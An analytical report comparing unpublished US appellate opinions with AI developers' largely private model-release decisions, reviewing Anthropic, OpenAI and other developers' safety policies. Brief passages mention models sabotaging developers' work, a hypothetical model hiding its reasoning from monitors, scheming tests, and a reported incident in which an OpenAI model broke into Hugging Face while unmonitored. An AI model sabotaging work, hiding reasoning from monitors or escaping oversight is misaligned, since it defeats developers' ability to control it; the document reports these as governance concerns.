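# Unpublished Release Decisions at AI Developers: Do They Act as Precedent, and Could They Be Made Citable?

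## What is a shadow body of law, and what makes a decision citable?

AI developers repeatedly decide whether a model is safe enough to use. A release decision may open the model to the company's own staff, selected outsiders or the public. Staff often get access first, and their use of the model is called internal deployment. Developers publish part of their reasoning but keep most of it private, so outsiders seldom know whether the people who approve a new model look back at how they approved the last one, or whether a colleague who disagreed could hold them to that earlier decision.

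American lawyers have argued over a similar problem since the 1970s. The federal courts of appeals, which hear appeals from trial courts and government agencies, mark most of their decisions "unpublished", and for decades many of these courts barred lawyers from citing them in later cases. Judges and lawyers kept reading them anyway. Critics began to speak of a shadow body of law, meaning decisions that shape later practice even though nobody is allowed to cite them or few people can find them.

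### Published, citable and binding

A precedent is a past decision that counts as a reason for deciding a similar later case the same way. Suppose a court rules that a tax claim counts as filed on the day it is posted, even if it arrives after the deadline. The next person whose claim arrives late will point to that ruling. If the precedent is binding, the judge must follow it, distinguish it or, in some courts, overrule it. Distinguishing a precedent means declining to follow it because the new case differs in a way that matters, perhaps because this claimant used a private courier. If the precedent is only persuasive, such as a ruling from another country, the judge need only consider it.

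*A New Proposal to Permit Lawyers To Cite "Unpublished" Opinions* (Dorf, 2003) traces the practice to thirteenth-century England, where students attending court compiled summaries called year books. Judges consulted them as evidence of what earlier courts had done, but did not feel obliged to do the same. Dorf gives two reasons why that obligation later developed. Lawyers thought that judge-made law reflected the customs of the nation, which only legislation could change. They also thought it unfair to judge two people in relevantly similar cases by different rules. The second reason can apply outside medieval England, and even outside courts.

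Publication, citation and precedent are related but separate, as Cleveland (2010) stresses in *Local Rules in the Wake of Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 32.1*. Courts call an opinion published if the judges have chosen it for the official printed reports. The term misleads newcomers because "unpublished" decisions are public too, as the South Carolina Bar's *South Carolina Court of Appeals* notes. In ordinary legal usage, an opinion is citable if a lawyer may invoke it in argument, and binding if a later court must follow it unless that court can distinguish or overrule it.

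In practice, a decision's availability does not determine whether lawyers can cite it. Before the 1970s, an American lawyer who found a helpful unpublished ruling could generally cite it as precedent, according to Dorf. By 2003, several federal appeals courts had come to prohibit lawyers from citing unpublished opinions, even though anyone could read them in a free online database. Dorf observed that a lawyer in such a court could cite a newspaper editorial or a closing speech from a television drama, but not the court's own unpublished decisions.

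### How most opinions came to be unpublished

In 1964 the Judicial Conference, the policy-making body of the federal courts, recommended that judges publish only opinions "of general precedential value". Its stated reason, quoted in Cleveland's *Overturning the Last Stone*, was that law libraries were becoming harder and more expensive to keep up. Little happened at first. In 1971 the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, reported wide agreement that courts published too much, and the following year the Conference asked each regional court, or circuit, for a plan.

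In 1973 a committee of judges and lawyers drafted a model rule for deciding which opinions to publish. An opinion would be published if it set out or changed a rule of law, involved an issue of continuing public interest, criticized existing law or resolved a conflict between authorities. Courts would mark everything else "Not Designated for Publication". The committee also recommended a ban on citing unpublished opinions, because if lawyers could cite them, somebody would start selling them. It took no position on whether these opinions would still bind later courts, calling the question a "morass of jurisprudence". By 1976 every federal appeals court had rules limiting publication. Within a few years the circuits' rules generally also said that unpublished opinions were not precedent, a step that Cleveland regards as new in the history of the common law.

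Richard Arnold, a judge on the Eighth Circuit, wrote in 1999 that "the bar is gagged." If his court had decided a point yesterday in an unpublished opinion, lawyers could not remind it of that today.

The share of opinions left unpublished rose for decades. *A Closer Look at Unpublished Opinions in the United States Courts* (Hannon 2001) compiles official figures showing that it was 63.4% in 1987, 68.4% in 1990 and 79.8% in 2000. It was about 80% in 2004. The circuits differed widely, and only some had based their rules on the 1973 draft. In 2000, the Fourth Circuit left 90.5% of its opinions unpublished, while the Seventh left 56.5%. A gap that large is hard to explain by differences in the cases alone, which suggests that local rules and habits also had considerable influence on which opinions were labeled unpublished.

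### Carpenter's phrase and the evidence behind it

The usual reference for "shadow body of law" is Carpenter's *The No-citation Rule for Unpublished Opinions* (1998), whose subtitle raises the question of whether relief for overloaded courts can justify secrecy. The phrase goes with a complaint about unfair use and unequal access. A citation ban stops lawyers from naming a decision but not from learning from it, so those who have seen the decision have an advantage.

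A post on the Cal Blog of Appeal, *The “underground body of law”*, notes that a lawyer who finds the perfect case, then discovers that California's rules forbid citing it, can still use it to build an argument and think through the issues. The court then hears the reasoning without being told its source. *Unpublished Opinions and No Citation Rules in the Trial Courts* warns that bans on citing unpublished opinions may invite "subterfuge" and occasionally open defiance. Judges could draw on these opinions too, if only by remembering cases they had decided themselves. A federal commission that surveyed judges and lawyers in the late 1990s found that substantial numbers of both read unpublished opinions.

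The government had more access to unpublished opinions than people who litigated against it only once. Robel (1989), in *The Myth of the Disposable Opinion*, surveyed government litigants about whether and how they used unpublished opinions, and counted them among the chief unanticipated beneficiaries of limited publication. Before online databases, courts generally sent an unpublished opinion only to the parties, so a prisoner who appealed once would receive one opinion, while the government lawyers on the other side could have received hundreds. Robel doubted that both sides in such disputes could monitor the court equally well.

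None of this would matter much if unpublished opinions only repeated settled law, as they should under the 1973 criteria. In 1990 the political scientist Donald Songer proposed a way to check whether they do. When an appeals court reverses a trial judge, it is nearly always on a question of law, which means that at least one judge misunderstood the law and that it needed clarifying. Under the criteria, then, there should be almost no reversals among unpublished opinions.

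Hannon, a law librarian, ran that check and several others by searching Westlaw, a commercial legal database. An earlier study by William Reynolds and William Richman had found that 1,018 of 7,720 unpublished opinions from 1978–79, or about 13%, did something other than affirm. For the year 2000, Hannon found 2,156 unpublished opinions that reversed, vacated or sent back the decision below, and 10,150 that affirmed. He reported this as one in 4.7, which is the ratio of the first group to the second. The first group made up 17.5% of the opinions he counted, so the share had risen since the 1970s, but by less than his comparison implies.

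Dissents offer another test, because a judge who dissents evidently did not find the case easy. Reynolds and Richman had counted 38 unpublished and 512 published opinions in which a judge wrote separately, either to dissent or to concur for different reasons. For the period from 1990 to early 2001, Hannon counted 2,007 unpublished and 8,319 published. The unpublished share thus rose from about 7% to about 19%, partly because unpublished opinions of every kind became more common. Disagreement was still rare in unpublished opinions. The courts issued some 208,000 of them between 1990 and 2000, and only one or two in a hundred drew a separate opinion, even after allowing for three circuits that withheld their texts.

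Some of Hannon's other figures support the courts. In unpublished criminal appeals, affirmances outnumbered reversals and similar outcomes by 8.6 to 1, compared with 2.2 to 1 in published ones. In appeals involving the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency for disputes between employers and unions, the Board won 27 times as often as it lost in unpublished opinions and 3.3 times as often in published ones. We would expect roughly this pattern if judges decide most weak appeals in unpublished opinions. The evidence supports a narrower charge, that several thousand of the unpublished cases were not routine. The Supreme Court agreed to review at least 57 unpublished decisions and reversed or vacated 40.

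Merritt and Brudney (2001), in *Stalking Secret Law*, examined appeals from agency decisions and looked for factors that predicted whether the court would publish its opinion. Some matched the official criteria for publication, such as a decision to reverse the agency. Others were not among those criteria, such as the number of judges on the panel who had attended elite law schools. They also found substantial partisan disagreement within the unpublished opinions, which would be surprising if the law had dictated the answers.

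Later work examines the people involved. *Is Unpublished Unequal* draws on more than 400,000 appeals and a sample of more than 1,400 unpublished opinions to compare how often different types of case and party go without a published opinion. It warns that the high rates it finds may be hard to reconcile with equal treatment. McAlister's *Downright Indifference* describes a second-tier process in which staff attorneys handle the appeals of litigants too poor to pay. Varsava's *Opinion Authorship and Precedential Status* (2024) found that, other factors being equal, courts were more likely to publish opinions by men than by women, and by white judges than by Black judges. Because only published opinions are binding, these differences affect whose reasoning becomes law.

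### The case for leaving decisions unpublished

Boyce Martin, then chief judge of the Sixth Circuit, defended the practice in 1999. He argued that courts produced too much text containing too little new law, and that judges with limited time should spend it on the cases that would guide others. Workloads did rise. According to Cleveland's figures, the appeals courts disposed of 10,699 cases in 1970 with 97 active judges, or about 110 per judge, and 67,582 cases in 2005 with 167 judges, or about 405 per judge.

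Some also defended the ban on citing unpublished opinions. In 1990 the Wisconsin Supreme Court, in *Matter of Amendment of Section (Rule) 809.23 (3)*, refused to let lawyers cite them even for their persuasive value. It acknowledged sound arguments for allowing this but concluded that its reasons for keeping the limit outweighed them. Justice Shirley Abrahamson dissented because her colleagues had settled the matter in private. FindLaw's column *The Proposed Change to the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure* argued that judges do not give every case the same attention, and that a ban on citing the hurried decisions merely reflects this. Judge Richard Posner admitted that most judges, himself included, took less care over unpublished decisions.

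Dorf found a contradiction in the workload argument. If unpublished opinions add nothing to the law, giving them the force of precedent does no harm, because a later court would reach the same result without them. A court needs the power to deny an opinion that force only when the opinion does add something. Dorf also reported accounts from lawyers and former law clerks that judges sometimes left opinions unpublished to avoid wrestling with a hard case. These accounts are anecdotal, but they fit the reversals and dissents that Hannon counted. Hannon also quotes Robel's separate objection that judges usually decide whether to label an opinion unpublished when it is still hard to predict how useful the opinion will be.

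Dorf took one practical objection seriously. A court that must treat every opinion as precedent can respond by writing fewer opinions and issuing bare orders, "affirmed" or "reversed", without giving reasons. Every decision would then be a precedent, but nobody could tell what it stood for. Dorf answered that American lawyers regard a written explanation as part of a fair proceeding, and that the remedy for overload is more judges or fewer cases. This answer is weaker than the rest of his case because it relies on professional culture to resist the pressure that produced unpublished opinions.

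### Anastasoff and Hart

In 2000, a panel of the Eighth Circuit held in *Anastasoff v. United States* that its own court's rule that unpublished opinions were not precedent was unconstitutional. Article III of the Constitution gives federal courts "the judicial power". Judge Arnold reasoned that the founding generation understood that power to include a duty to respect past decisions, so a court cannot decide a case and also declare that the decision has no force in later cases. The full Eighth Circuit vacated the ruling later that year because the underlying dispute had become moot (Barnett, *From Anastasoff to Hart to West's Federal Appendix*).

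The Ninth Circuit gave the opposite answer in *Hart v. Massanari* (2001). *Unpublished Appellate Opinions Are Still Commonplace* (Bayer, 2009) quotes the opinion's central claim, that a court's function includes "managing precedent to develop a coherent body of circuit law". On this view, a court that gave every hurried disposition the force of law would produce contradictions, and choosing which decisions become precedent is part of its job.

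Arnold held that a decision has authority because a court made it, while the Ninth Circuit held that judges confer that authority and can withhold it. Arnold's position protects later litigants from a court that would rather ignore its earlier decisions, but it also makes careless opinions binding. The Ninth Circuit's position depends on judges withholding authority for good reasons, and their selection can produce the conflicts it was meant to prevent. A first-hand account on the TeachPrivacy blog describes an appeal in which the government pleaded with the court to settle an issue in a published opinion, because several earlier panels had reached opposite results in unpublished dispositions.

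The other circuits followed *Hart* in practice. The Supreme Court has not decided the question. *Draining the Morass* (Cleveland, 2009) counted more than thirty petitions that raised it. The Court accepted one but resolved that case on other grounds.

### What Rule 32.1 changed

The rule-makers addressed the part of the problem they could agree on, and their proposal still drew more than 500 public comments. Under Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 32.1, a court may not prohibit or restrict the citation of federal opinions marked "unpublished", "non-precedential" or the like if they were issued on or after January 1, 2007. Each circuit's own rules still govern the citation of older opinions. According to the official comment, the rule "says nothing about what effect a court must give" to an unpublished opinion.

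The circuits continued to answer that question differently. The Ninth Circuit's rule states that unpublished dispositions are not precedent. The District of Columbia Circuit allows lawyers to cite its unpublished orders from 2002 onwards "as precedent". In Cleveland's reading, the committee professed neutrality but in effect gave these opinions persuasive force, like that of a treatise or a ruling from elsewhere. The table shows how, by his account, the three properties have combined.

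| Decisions | Published | Citable | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early English courts | Rarely | Yes | Only as a line of similar decisions |
| US federal appeals courts, about 1900 to the mid-1970s | Nearly all | Yes | Yes |
| Unpublished opinions in the stricter circuits, late 1970s to 2006 | No, though many later appeared online | No | No |
| Unpublished opinions in the Ninth Circuit since 2007 | In practice, yes | Yes | No |

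Permission to cite did not reverse the growth of unpublished opinions. They made up 84.1% of the total in the year to September 2006, just before the rule took effect, and nearly 90% a decade later. *Invisible Adjudication* (2018) gives 96.3% for the Fourth Circuit in the year to September 2016. These counts don't measure subtler effects, such as whether judges write more carefully now that lawyers can quote them, or how often a cited unpublished opinion changes a result. Several states have gone further than the federal courts. *Appellate Court Rules Governing Publication, Citation, and Precedential Value of Opinions* (Cleveland, 2015) found that since 2004 seven more states had begun to allow citation, Louisiana had given unpublished opinions precedential value, and five states had stopped issuing them.

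A court decision can be citable without being binding, even when it addresses a hard question. In 2015 The New York Times described a Fourth Circuit decision that was closely reasoned and split the judges 2 to 1, both signs of a hard question. The decision was marked "unpublished". Lawyers could cite it in any later case, but no later panel had to follow it. The Supreme Court declined to review it, with Justices Clarence Thomas and Antonin Scalia dissenting.

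### A working definition of "citable"

In the court rules, "citable" means only that a lawyer may mention the decision. In the rest of this report, a decision is citable if people in a later case can identify it, read it and invoke it, so that the decision-maker has to respond to it. This fuller sense is more useful for institutions that have no lawyers arguing before them.

The courts have at times failed on each of these points. From 1972 the official reporter listed many unpublished decisions in tables that gave the parties' names, docket number, date and outcome. This was enough to identify a decision, but the tables gave no reasons. Hannon searched about 335,100 unpublished decisions on Westlaw for references to legal authority, as a rough sign of reasoning, and found such references in about 136,000. Many of the rest came from the three circuits that withheld their texts, so those decisions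 may have contained reasons that outsiders could not read. Some circuits also banned lawyers from citing unpublished decisions, even when they had the full text.

The duty to answer goes beyond Rule 32.1, under which a judge need not respond to a citation to an unpublished opinion. The decision-maker can answer by following the earlier decision, distinguishing it or explaining why it was wrong, so a decision can be citable without being binding.

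## How do AI developers approve a model, and what do they write down?

An engineer who thinks a new release decision contradicts an old one can argue this only if somebody wrote the old decision down and the company lets the engineer read it. AI developers' published safety policies outline who makes these decisions and which documents they use. The policies are good evidence of what a company has promised, but weaker evidence of what its staff do. They also change often. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026.

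A new model usually reaches the public in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists these as research, internal deployment and external deployment. Policies generally describe external deployment in far more detail than the point when ordinary staff first get access.

### Inside Anthropic, from first use to public release

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8 and appears to be the latest, makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for approving "relevant" decisions to develop or deploy models. The officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, bases each approval on the company's risk assessments. The policy does not specify which decisions are relevant or what document, if any, the officer must have before Anthropic's researchers start using a new model.

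Anthropic's next duty depends on how dangerous it thinks the model is. The policy focuses on two risks from models used inside the company: a model with goals its developers did not intend could sabotage their work, and models could automate AI research itself. If Anthropic determines that the new model could pose much greater risks of these kinds than any model it has already analyzed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The 30 days start at that determination, so employees may have used the model for more than a month before outsiders read anything about it. If Anthropic judges the model no riskier than its predecessors, the policy does not require it to publish anything at this stage.

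When Anthropic publicly releases a model, it publishes a system card with the model's test results and safeguards. Anthropic must add a fuller risk analysis if the model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has publicly analyzed.

The most thorough document is Anthropic's Risk Report, which the company publishes on a separate timetable, every three to six months. It covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, including any that Anthropic deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The report must set out the threats, the evidence on each model, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk.

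Anthropic's specialists draft the report. Other staff then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who together decide whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to any deployment plans that depend on it. They don't have to reply to the feedback. Once they approve the report, they send it, with their decision and the internal feedback, to the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors.

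The Board and the Trust therefore normally hear about a decision after the two executives have made it. Anthropic needs their approval only when it relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already create. This extra approval is sensible because a company could use the argument to excuse almost any release while its competitors keep releasing models. But Anthropic's executives are the first to judge whether the argument plays a "major role" in their decision.

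Anthropic then prepares a public version of the report. It may remove material to comply with the law, protect trade secrets or personal privacy, or avoid helping someone cause harm. Since July it has had to disclose each redaction, and it aims to give a brief reason. The July revision also changed who inside the company must receive the full text, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. The rest of the regular-clearance staff receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some information is both material to its risk assessment and too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company. Employees who receive the redacted version may therefore not see the passage that explains why the executives approved a model.

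An outside reviewer must see the full report only when the Trust requests a review, or when the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the redactions keep public readers from judging Anthropic's conclusions.

### Anthropic's duty to look back

Anthropic can approve an internal model the week after one Risk Report appears and replace it before the next, so the model could escape review. The policy partly closes this gap by requiring each report to discuss decisions to deploy the riskier internal models that fell between reports. Anthropic must explain how it made those decisions and whether they still appear reasonable in light of noteworthy new information.

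This is the clearest promise in either Anthropic's or OpenAI's policy to reopen an internal release decision in writing. It applies only to models that Anthropic itself has judged significantly riskier than earlier ones. Anthropic also conducts the review and must say whether the old decision was reasonable, but the people approving the next model are not required to consult it.

Another provision comes closer to legal precedent. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must keep its later practice consistent with that description or track and report noteworthy departures. For example, if a report described a certain level of monitoring for models that staff use, and the company reduced it six months later, Anthropic would have to report the change and what it means for the level of risk. However, the provision covers only safeguards, not the reasoning by which the executives concluded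 that a model was safe enough.

### Who decides what the policy means?

The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". These calls matter because much of the policy depends on loose terms such as "significantly more capable" and "noteworthy". For example, the officer might decide in March that a moderate gain on a set of hacking tests does not make a model significantly more capable. If another team has a model with a similar gain in June, it will want to know whether the same reading holds. The policy does not require the officer to write the March ruling down, tell anyone about it or follow it in June. If Anthropic has internal safety precedents, they are likely to include rulings like this one, though no public evidence shows how many the officer has made.

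Some interpretations do become public when Anthropic amends the text. One of its capability thresholds concerns AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, which Anthropic defines partly as a doubling in the rate of progress. During 2026 its staff discussed whether a model would cross this threshold if AI tools kept overall progress steady only by making up for a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic decided that it would not, because the trend could continue without speeding up, and published its reasoning in the July changelog. Later readers can find that decision and argue from it.

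In an older example, Anthropic changed its rule after its staff had departed from it. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had also replaced some of the specified tests, although on one reading the policy required it to amend the text first. The new version extended the interval to six months and resolved the ambiguity. Anthropic judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk and promised to clarify ambiguities proactively in future. It was open about what went wrong, but did not say who had chosen the more permissive reading or whether anybody had objected at the time.

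Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy, including anonymously. Anthropic must investigate, document what it finds and update the Board every quarter. Since early 2026, employees have also been able to make informal inquiries about possible violations. These channels suit someone who believes the company broke a rule, but they are less useful to someone who believes the officer read the same phrase differently in two similar cases, because the policy contains no general duty to be consistent.

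When Anthropic introduced Risk Reports in February, it presented the new version of its policy partly as a way to make its decision-making more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). The company has also promised to regularly review how it carries out the policy. About once a year, an outside firm is to check whether the company followed its main procedures, but this check does not cover the substance of its decisions.

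### OpenAI's advisers and decision-makers

OpenAI separates the people who advise on a release from the people who decide. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for the most severe risks, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can approve or reject. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process.

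The advisers work from two reports. A capabilities report gives the test results they use to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold. If it has, a safeguards report describes how the model could cause severe harm, the company's protections, how well they work and how much risk is left. The framework commits OpenAI to documenting the advisers' decision and reasoning. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material, but that summary could leave out the reasoning.

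The advisers only recommend, so leadership can release a model against their advice. The board committee is the main check on that power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, notes that the restructuring agreements require the company to consider only its mission when making decisions about safety and security. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI oversees those decisions through the committee.

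It is unclear who now prepares the evidence. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### A written justification that can lapse

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. The Preparedness Framework remained the "foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The two documents set very different thresholds for severe harm. The Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses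 from a single incident.

OpenAI's most useful promise about records is in its Frontier Governance Framework. If the remaining risk is within acceptable levels, the company may approve a model for further development, for internal use where applicable, and for release. It then documents why it considers the risk acceptable and the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. The document draws on recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group and outside experts.

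Writing down those conditions would help anyone who later wanted to rely on the decision. Suppose OpenAI accepts a model's risks because the model cannot reliably hide its reasoning from a monitoring system, and writes in its justification that the conclusion depends on this weakness. When a successor learns to hide its reasoning, staff can see from the record that the old approval doesn't apply. If the record contained only the word "approved", they would have to remember why OpenAI accepted the earlier model's risks.

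OpenAI applies the framework's risk assessments to models it releases externally, but only "in some cases" to models it uses internally, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight. The framework doesn't name an individual who must sign the justification or set rules about which employees may read it. It makes one OpenAI company responsible for complying with California's law and an Irish subsidiary responsible in the European Union, where the subsidiary's board oversees the risks. It refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on who governs deployment.

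OpenAI also records its assessments in a model report and publishes details in system cards. Every six months it decides whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It can skip an update if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the EU's code of practice for AI developers. The last exemption depends on a comparison with an earlier model that serves as a safe reference, so the company can rely on an old assessment instead of doing a new one.

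In one passage of the framework, OpenAI relies directly on its past practice, explaining that it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This sounds like a settled, cautious approach to doubtful cases. The passage does not identify any model or date, so an outsider who wanted to hold OpenAI to the approach would have to search its other publications for the decisions behind it.

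### The revision that OpenAI announced in August

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise its Preparedness Framework, but gave no date. It made the announcement because OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and because early evidence suggested that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and that OpenAI no longer considered it suited to the systems the company was building.

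No revised framework appears to have come out by early December. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still judged Astra by the existing thresholds. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offered early guidelines and said that a framework to codify them was in progress. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already rely on them. OpenAI now believes its staff should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

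These guidelines include a step that is missing from both companies' published release procedures. After the training team has written its safety case, another colleague looks for holes in the argument and independently estimates the risk in a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist, the head of safety and a research head or vice president, any one of whom can veto the run. These details come from a Chinese-language news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* by 卜, which adds that OpenAI was still implementing the guidelines internally. Overseers such as the Safety and Security Committee could read the safety case, and auditors would have enough access to check it. If staff found a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, they would have to start the procedure for pausing every affected run.

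A duty to respond in writing is a large part of what would make a decision citable. OpenAI's guidelines impose this duty for training runs. A colleague who dissents can bring up an earlier case, but the guidelines don't require either side to look for one.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Google DeepMind also uses safety cases. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", which work much like other developers' capability thresholds. When a model reaches one of these levels, staff prepare a safety case, and one of the company's governance councils must find it adequate before general release. The 2025 version extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that reach the advanced levels for machine-learning research, reasoning that such models could pose risks even if they never left the company. This approval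 step for internal deployment is more explicit than any in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, but it covers only a narrow class of models. Google DeepMind publishes model cards and some test reports, but has made no general commitment to release its safety cases.

Under its Frontier AI Framework, from early 2025, Meta does not release a model it rates as high risk and limits access to a core research team. If it rates the risk as critical, it stops development and limits access to a small number of experts. Microsoft's framework from the same period requires staff to document a model's capabilities and remaining risks, and executive officers or their delegates make the final decision on deployment. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 sets numerical limits, one of which requires a model to answer fewer than one in 20 requests for restricted information. A numerical limit makes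 two decisions easy to compare, as long as the company keeps using the same test.

The table sets out the main documents under these policies.

| Developer | What staff write | Who reads it inside the company | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk Report, every three to six months | Chief executive, Responsible Scaling Officer, Board, Trust and at least 200 employees; other regular-clearance staff see a minimally redacted version | Redacted version |
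| Anthropic | Risk analysis of one model, if it is markedly riskier or more capable than earlier ones | No readership specified | The analysis |
| OpenAI | Capabilities and safeguards reports | Safety Advisory Group and leadership; employees may request a summary | Details in system cards |
| OpenAI | Justification for accepting a model's risks | No readership specified | No specific promise to publish it |
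| OpenAI | Safety case and dissent report for a training run, under the September 2026 guidelines | Senior leaders with a veto, oversight committee, auditors | No specific promise to publish them |
| Google DeepMind | Safety case | Governance councils | Model cards and some test reports |
| Meta | Risk assessment against its thresholds | Senior decision-makers | Information about released models |
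| Microsoft | Record of capabilities and remaining risks | Executive officers or their delegates | Summary of capabilities, limits and risk rating |
| xAI | Test results against numerical limits | Staff responsible for each risk | Model cards |

### What outsiders cannot see of internal deployment

Because the policies contain little about internal deployment, researchers have had to ask the companies directly. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades developers on safety, published their answers to its questions in *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). It asked whether outside evaluators had tested a model before or after the company made it broadly available to staff. One developer answered that the evaluators had finished some of their tests beforehand, namely those for hacking, scheming (pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate) and the model's awareness of its own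 situation. Another answered that outside evaluators had finished their tests only after broad internal deployment.

The survey also asked how much safety testing each company required before broad internal deployment. One possible answer was that the company had no formal requirements, so the researchers evidently did not assume that every developer had a procedure. The answers date from July 2025 and may not describe current practice.

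More recent evidence comes from companies' disclosures after something went wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) revealed that the company had paused internal access to a model after failures that its tests had missed, then restored limited access with new safeguards. In the August announcement, OpenAI said it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and training runs of its frontier models, which it considered the riskiest, and had left out some other work in which models used tools. The model that escaped was not being monitored. Constantin reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. Someone had evidently decided that this work needed less oversight, and the public learned of that decision only after the break-in.

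For most models, outsiders do not know when staff first got access, how many got it, who approved it, what that person had read, or whether anybody objected. They also do not know how often developers have refused internal access outright, because a refusal produces no system card. The outside assessors who began working inside OpenAI in November, under the program described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, may be able to answer some of these questions for that company.

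### Does any developer index its past decisions?

No AI developer is publicly known to keep an index of its past release decisions. Neither Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy nor OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework mentions one. The nearest equivalents are lists of changes to the rules. Anthropic's public page lists every version of its policy with a date, and includes a marked-up comparison with the previous text for several of them. OpenAI promises to publish a changelog within 30 days of any material update to its governance framework.

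Anthropic once planned something closer to an index of decisions. Version 2.0 of its policy, from October 2024, provided for a public page summarizing past reports on capabilities and safeguards. The current version commits the company to keeping its old safety roadmaps online but contains no similar commitment about release decisions.

Both companies are also building large archives of what their models do. Anthropic plans to collect logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats and suspicious behavior. OpenAI's training guidelines call for tamper-proof records of what its agents do in training, testing and internal deployment. Such logs could help an investigator reconstruct an incident, but they would not normally show why an executive thought the model was safe enough to use. Either company may keep a private register of those reasons. Without one, an employee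 who wants to know how the company handled a similar case has to search old Risk Reports and system cards, or find a colleague who was there.

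## Do earlier approvals guide later ones at AI developers?

Two release decisions can match even if the earlier one had no influence on the later one. The same executives may have made both, or different people may have applied the same written policy to similar models. An earlier decision is an internal safety precedent only if someone deciding the later case treats it as a reason. An outsider can look for signs of this by checking whether the people making the later decision name the earlier one, treat it as a reason, and explain why if they depart from it.

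Outsiders can apply these tests only to what companies publish, so they will miss a developer that argues from its old cases in private. They may also mistake a sentence copied from a developer's last system card for the use of precedent, even if nobody thought about the earlier case.

### When a developer cannot rule out a danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stronger set of protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These protections are meant to stop people from using a model to develop weapons of mass destruction and from stealing the model itself. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 needed these protections. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, it took this "precautionary and provisional" step because it could not clearly rule out the risks.

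Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) mentions the earlier decision that the company's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require ASL-3 protections. Anthropic began preparing them anyway because it thought its next models were increasingly likely to reach the threshold. This is a simple example of distinguishing an earlier case, since Anthropic named that case and gave a reason for treating the new one differently.

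The caution over Opus 4 came from Anthropic's written policy. Anthropic explained at the time that the policy requires stronger safeguards unless the company has determined that a model is far enough below a capability threshold. Anyone who applied that rule to Opus 4 would have reached the same result without looking at an earlier case.

Two months later OpenAI had a similar doubt about ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its users. A system meets OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it can meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The *ChatGPT agent system card* acknowledged that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the system could do this, but said the company had "chosen to take a precautionary approach". Fortune (2025) quoted Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's staff, who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the system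 without such protections.

The following month OpenAI classified GPT-5's reasoning model in the same way. It publicly cited the earlier decision on this question, the most important one in the release, beginning with "Similarly to ChatGPT agent" and then repeating the earlier explanation almost word for word.

It is less certain that OpenAI treated the earlier decision as a reason. The reason it gave, a lack of definitive evidence, would have justified caution about GPT-5 even if ChatGPT agent had never existed. But in July OpenAI had publicly described its approach to ChatGPT agent as a choice, so it would have needed to explain a different choice for GPT-5 in August.

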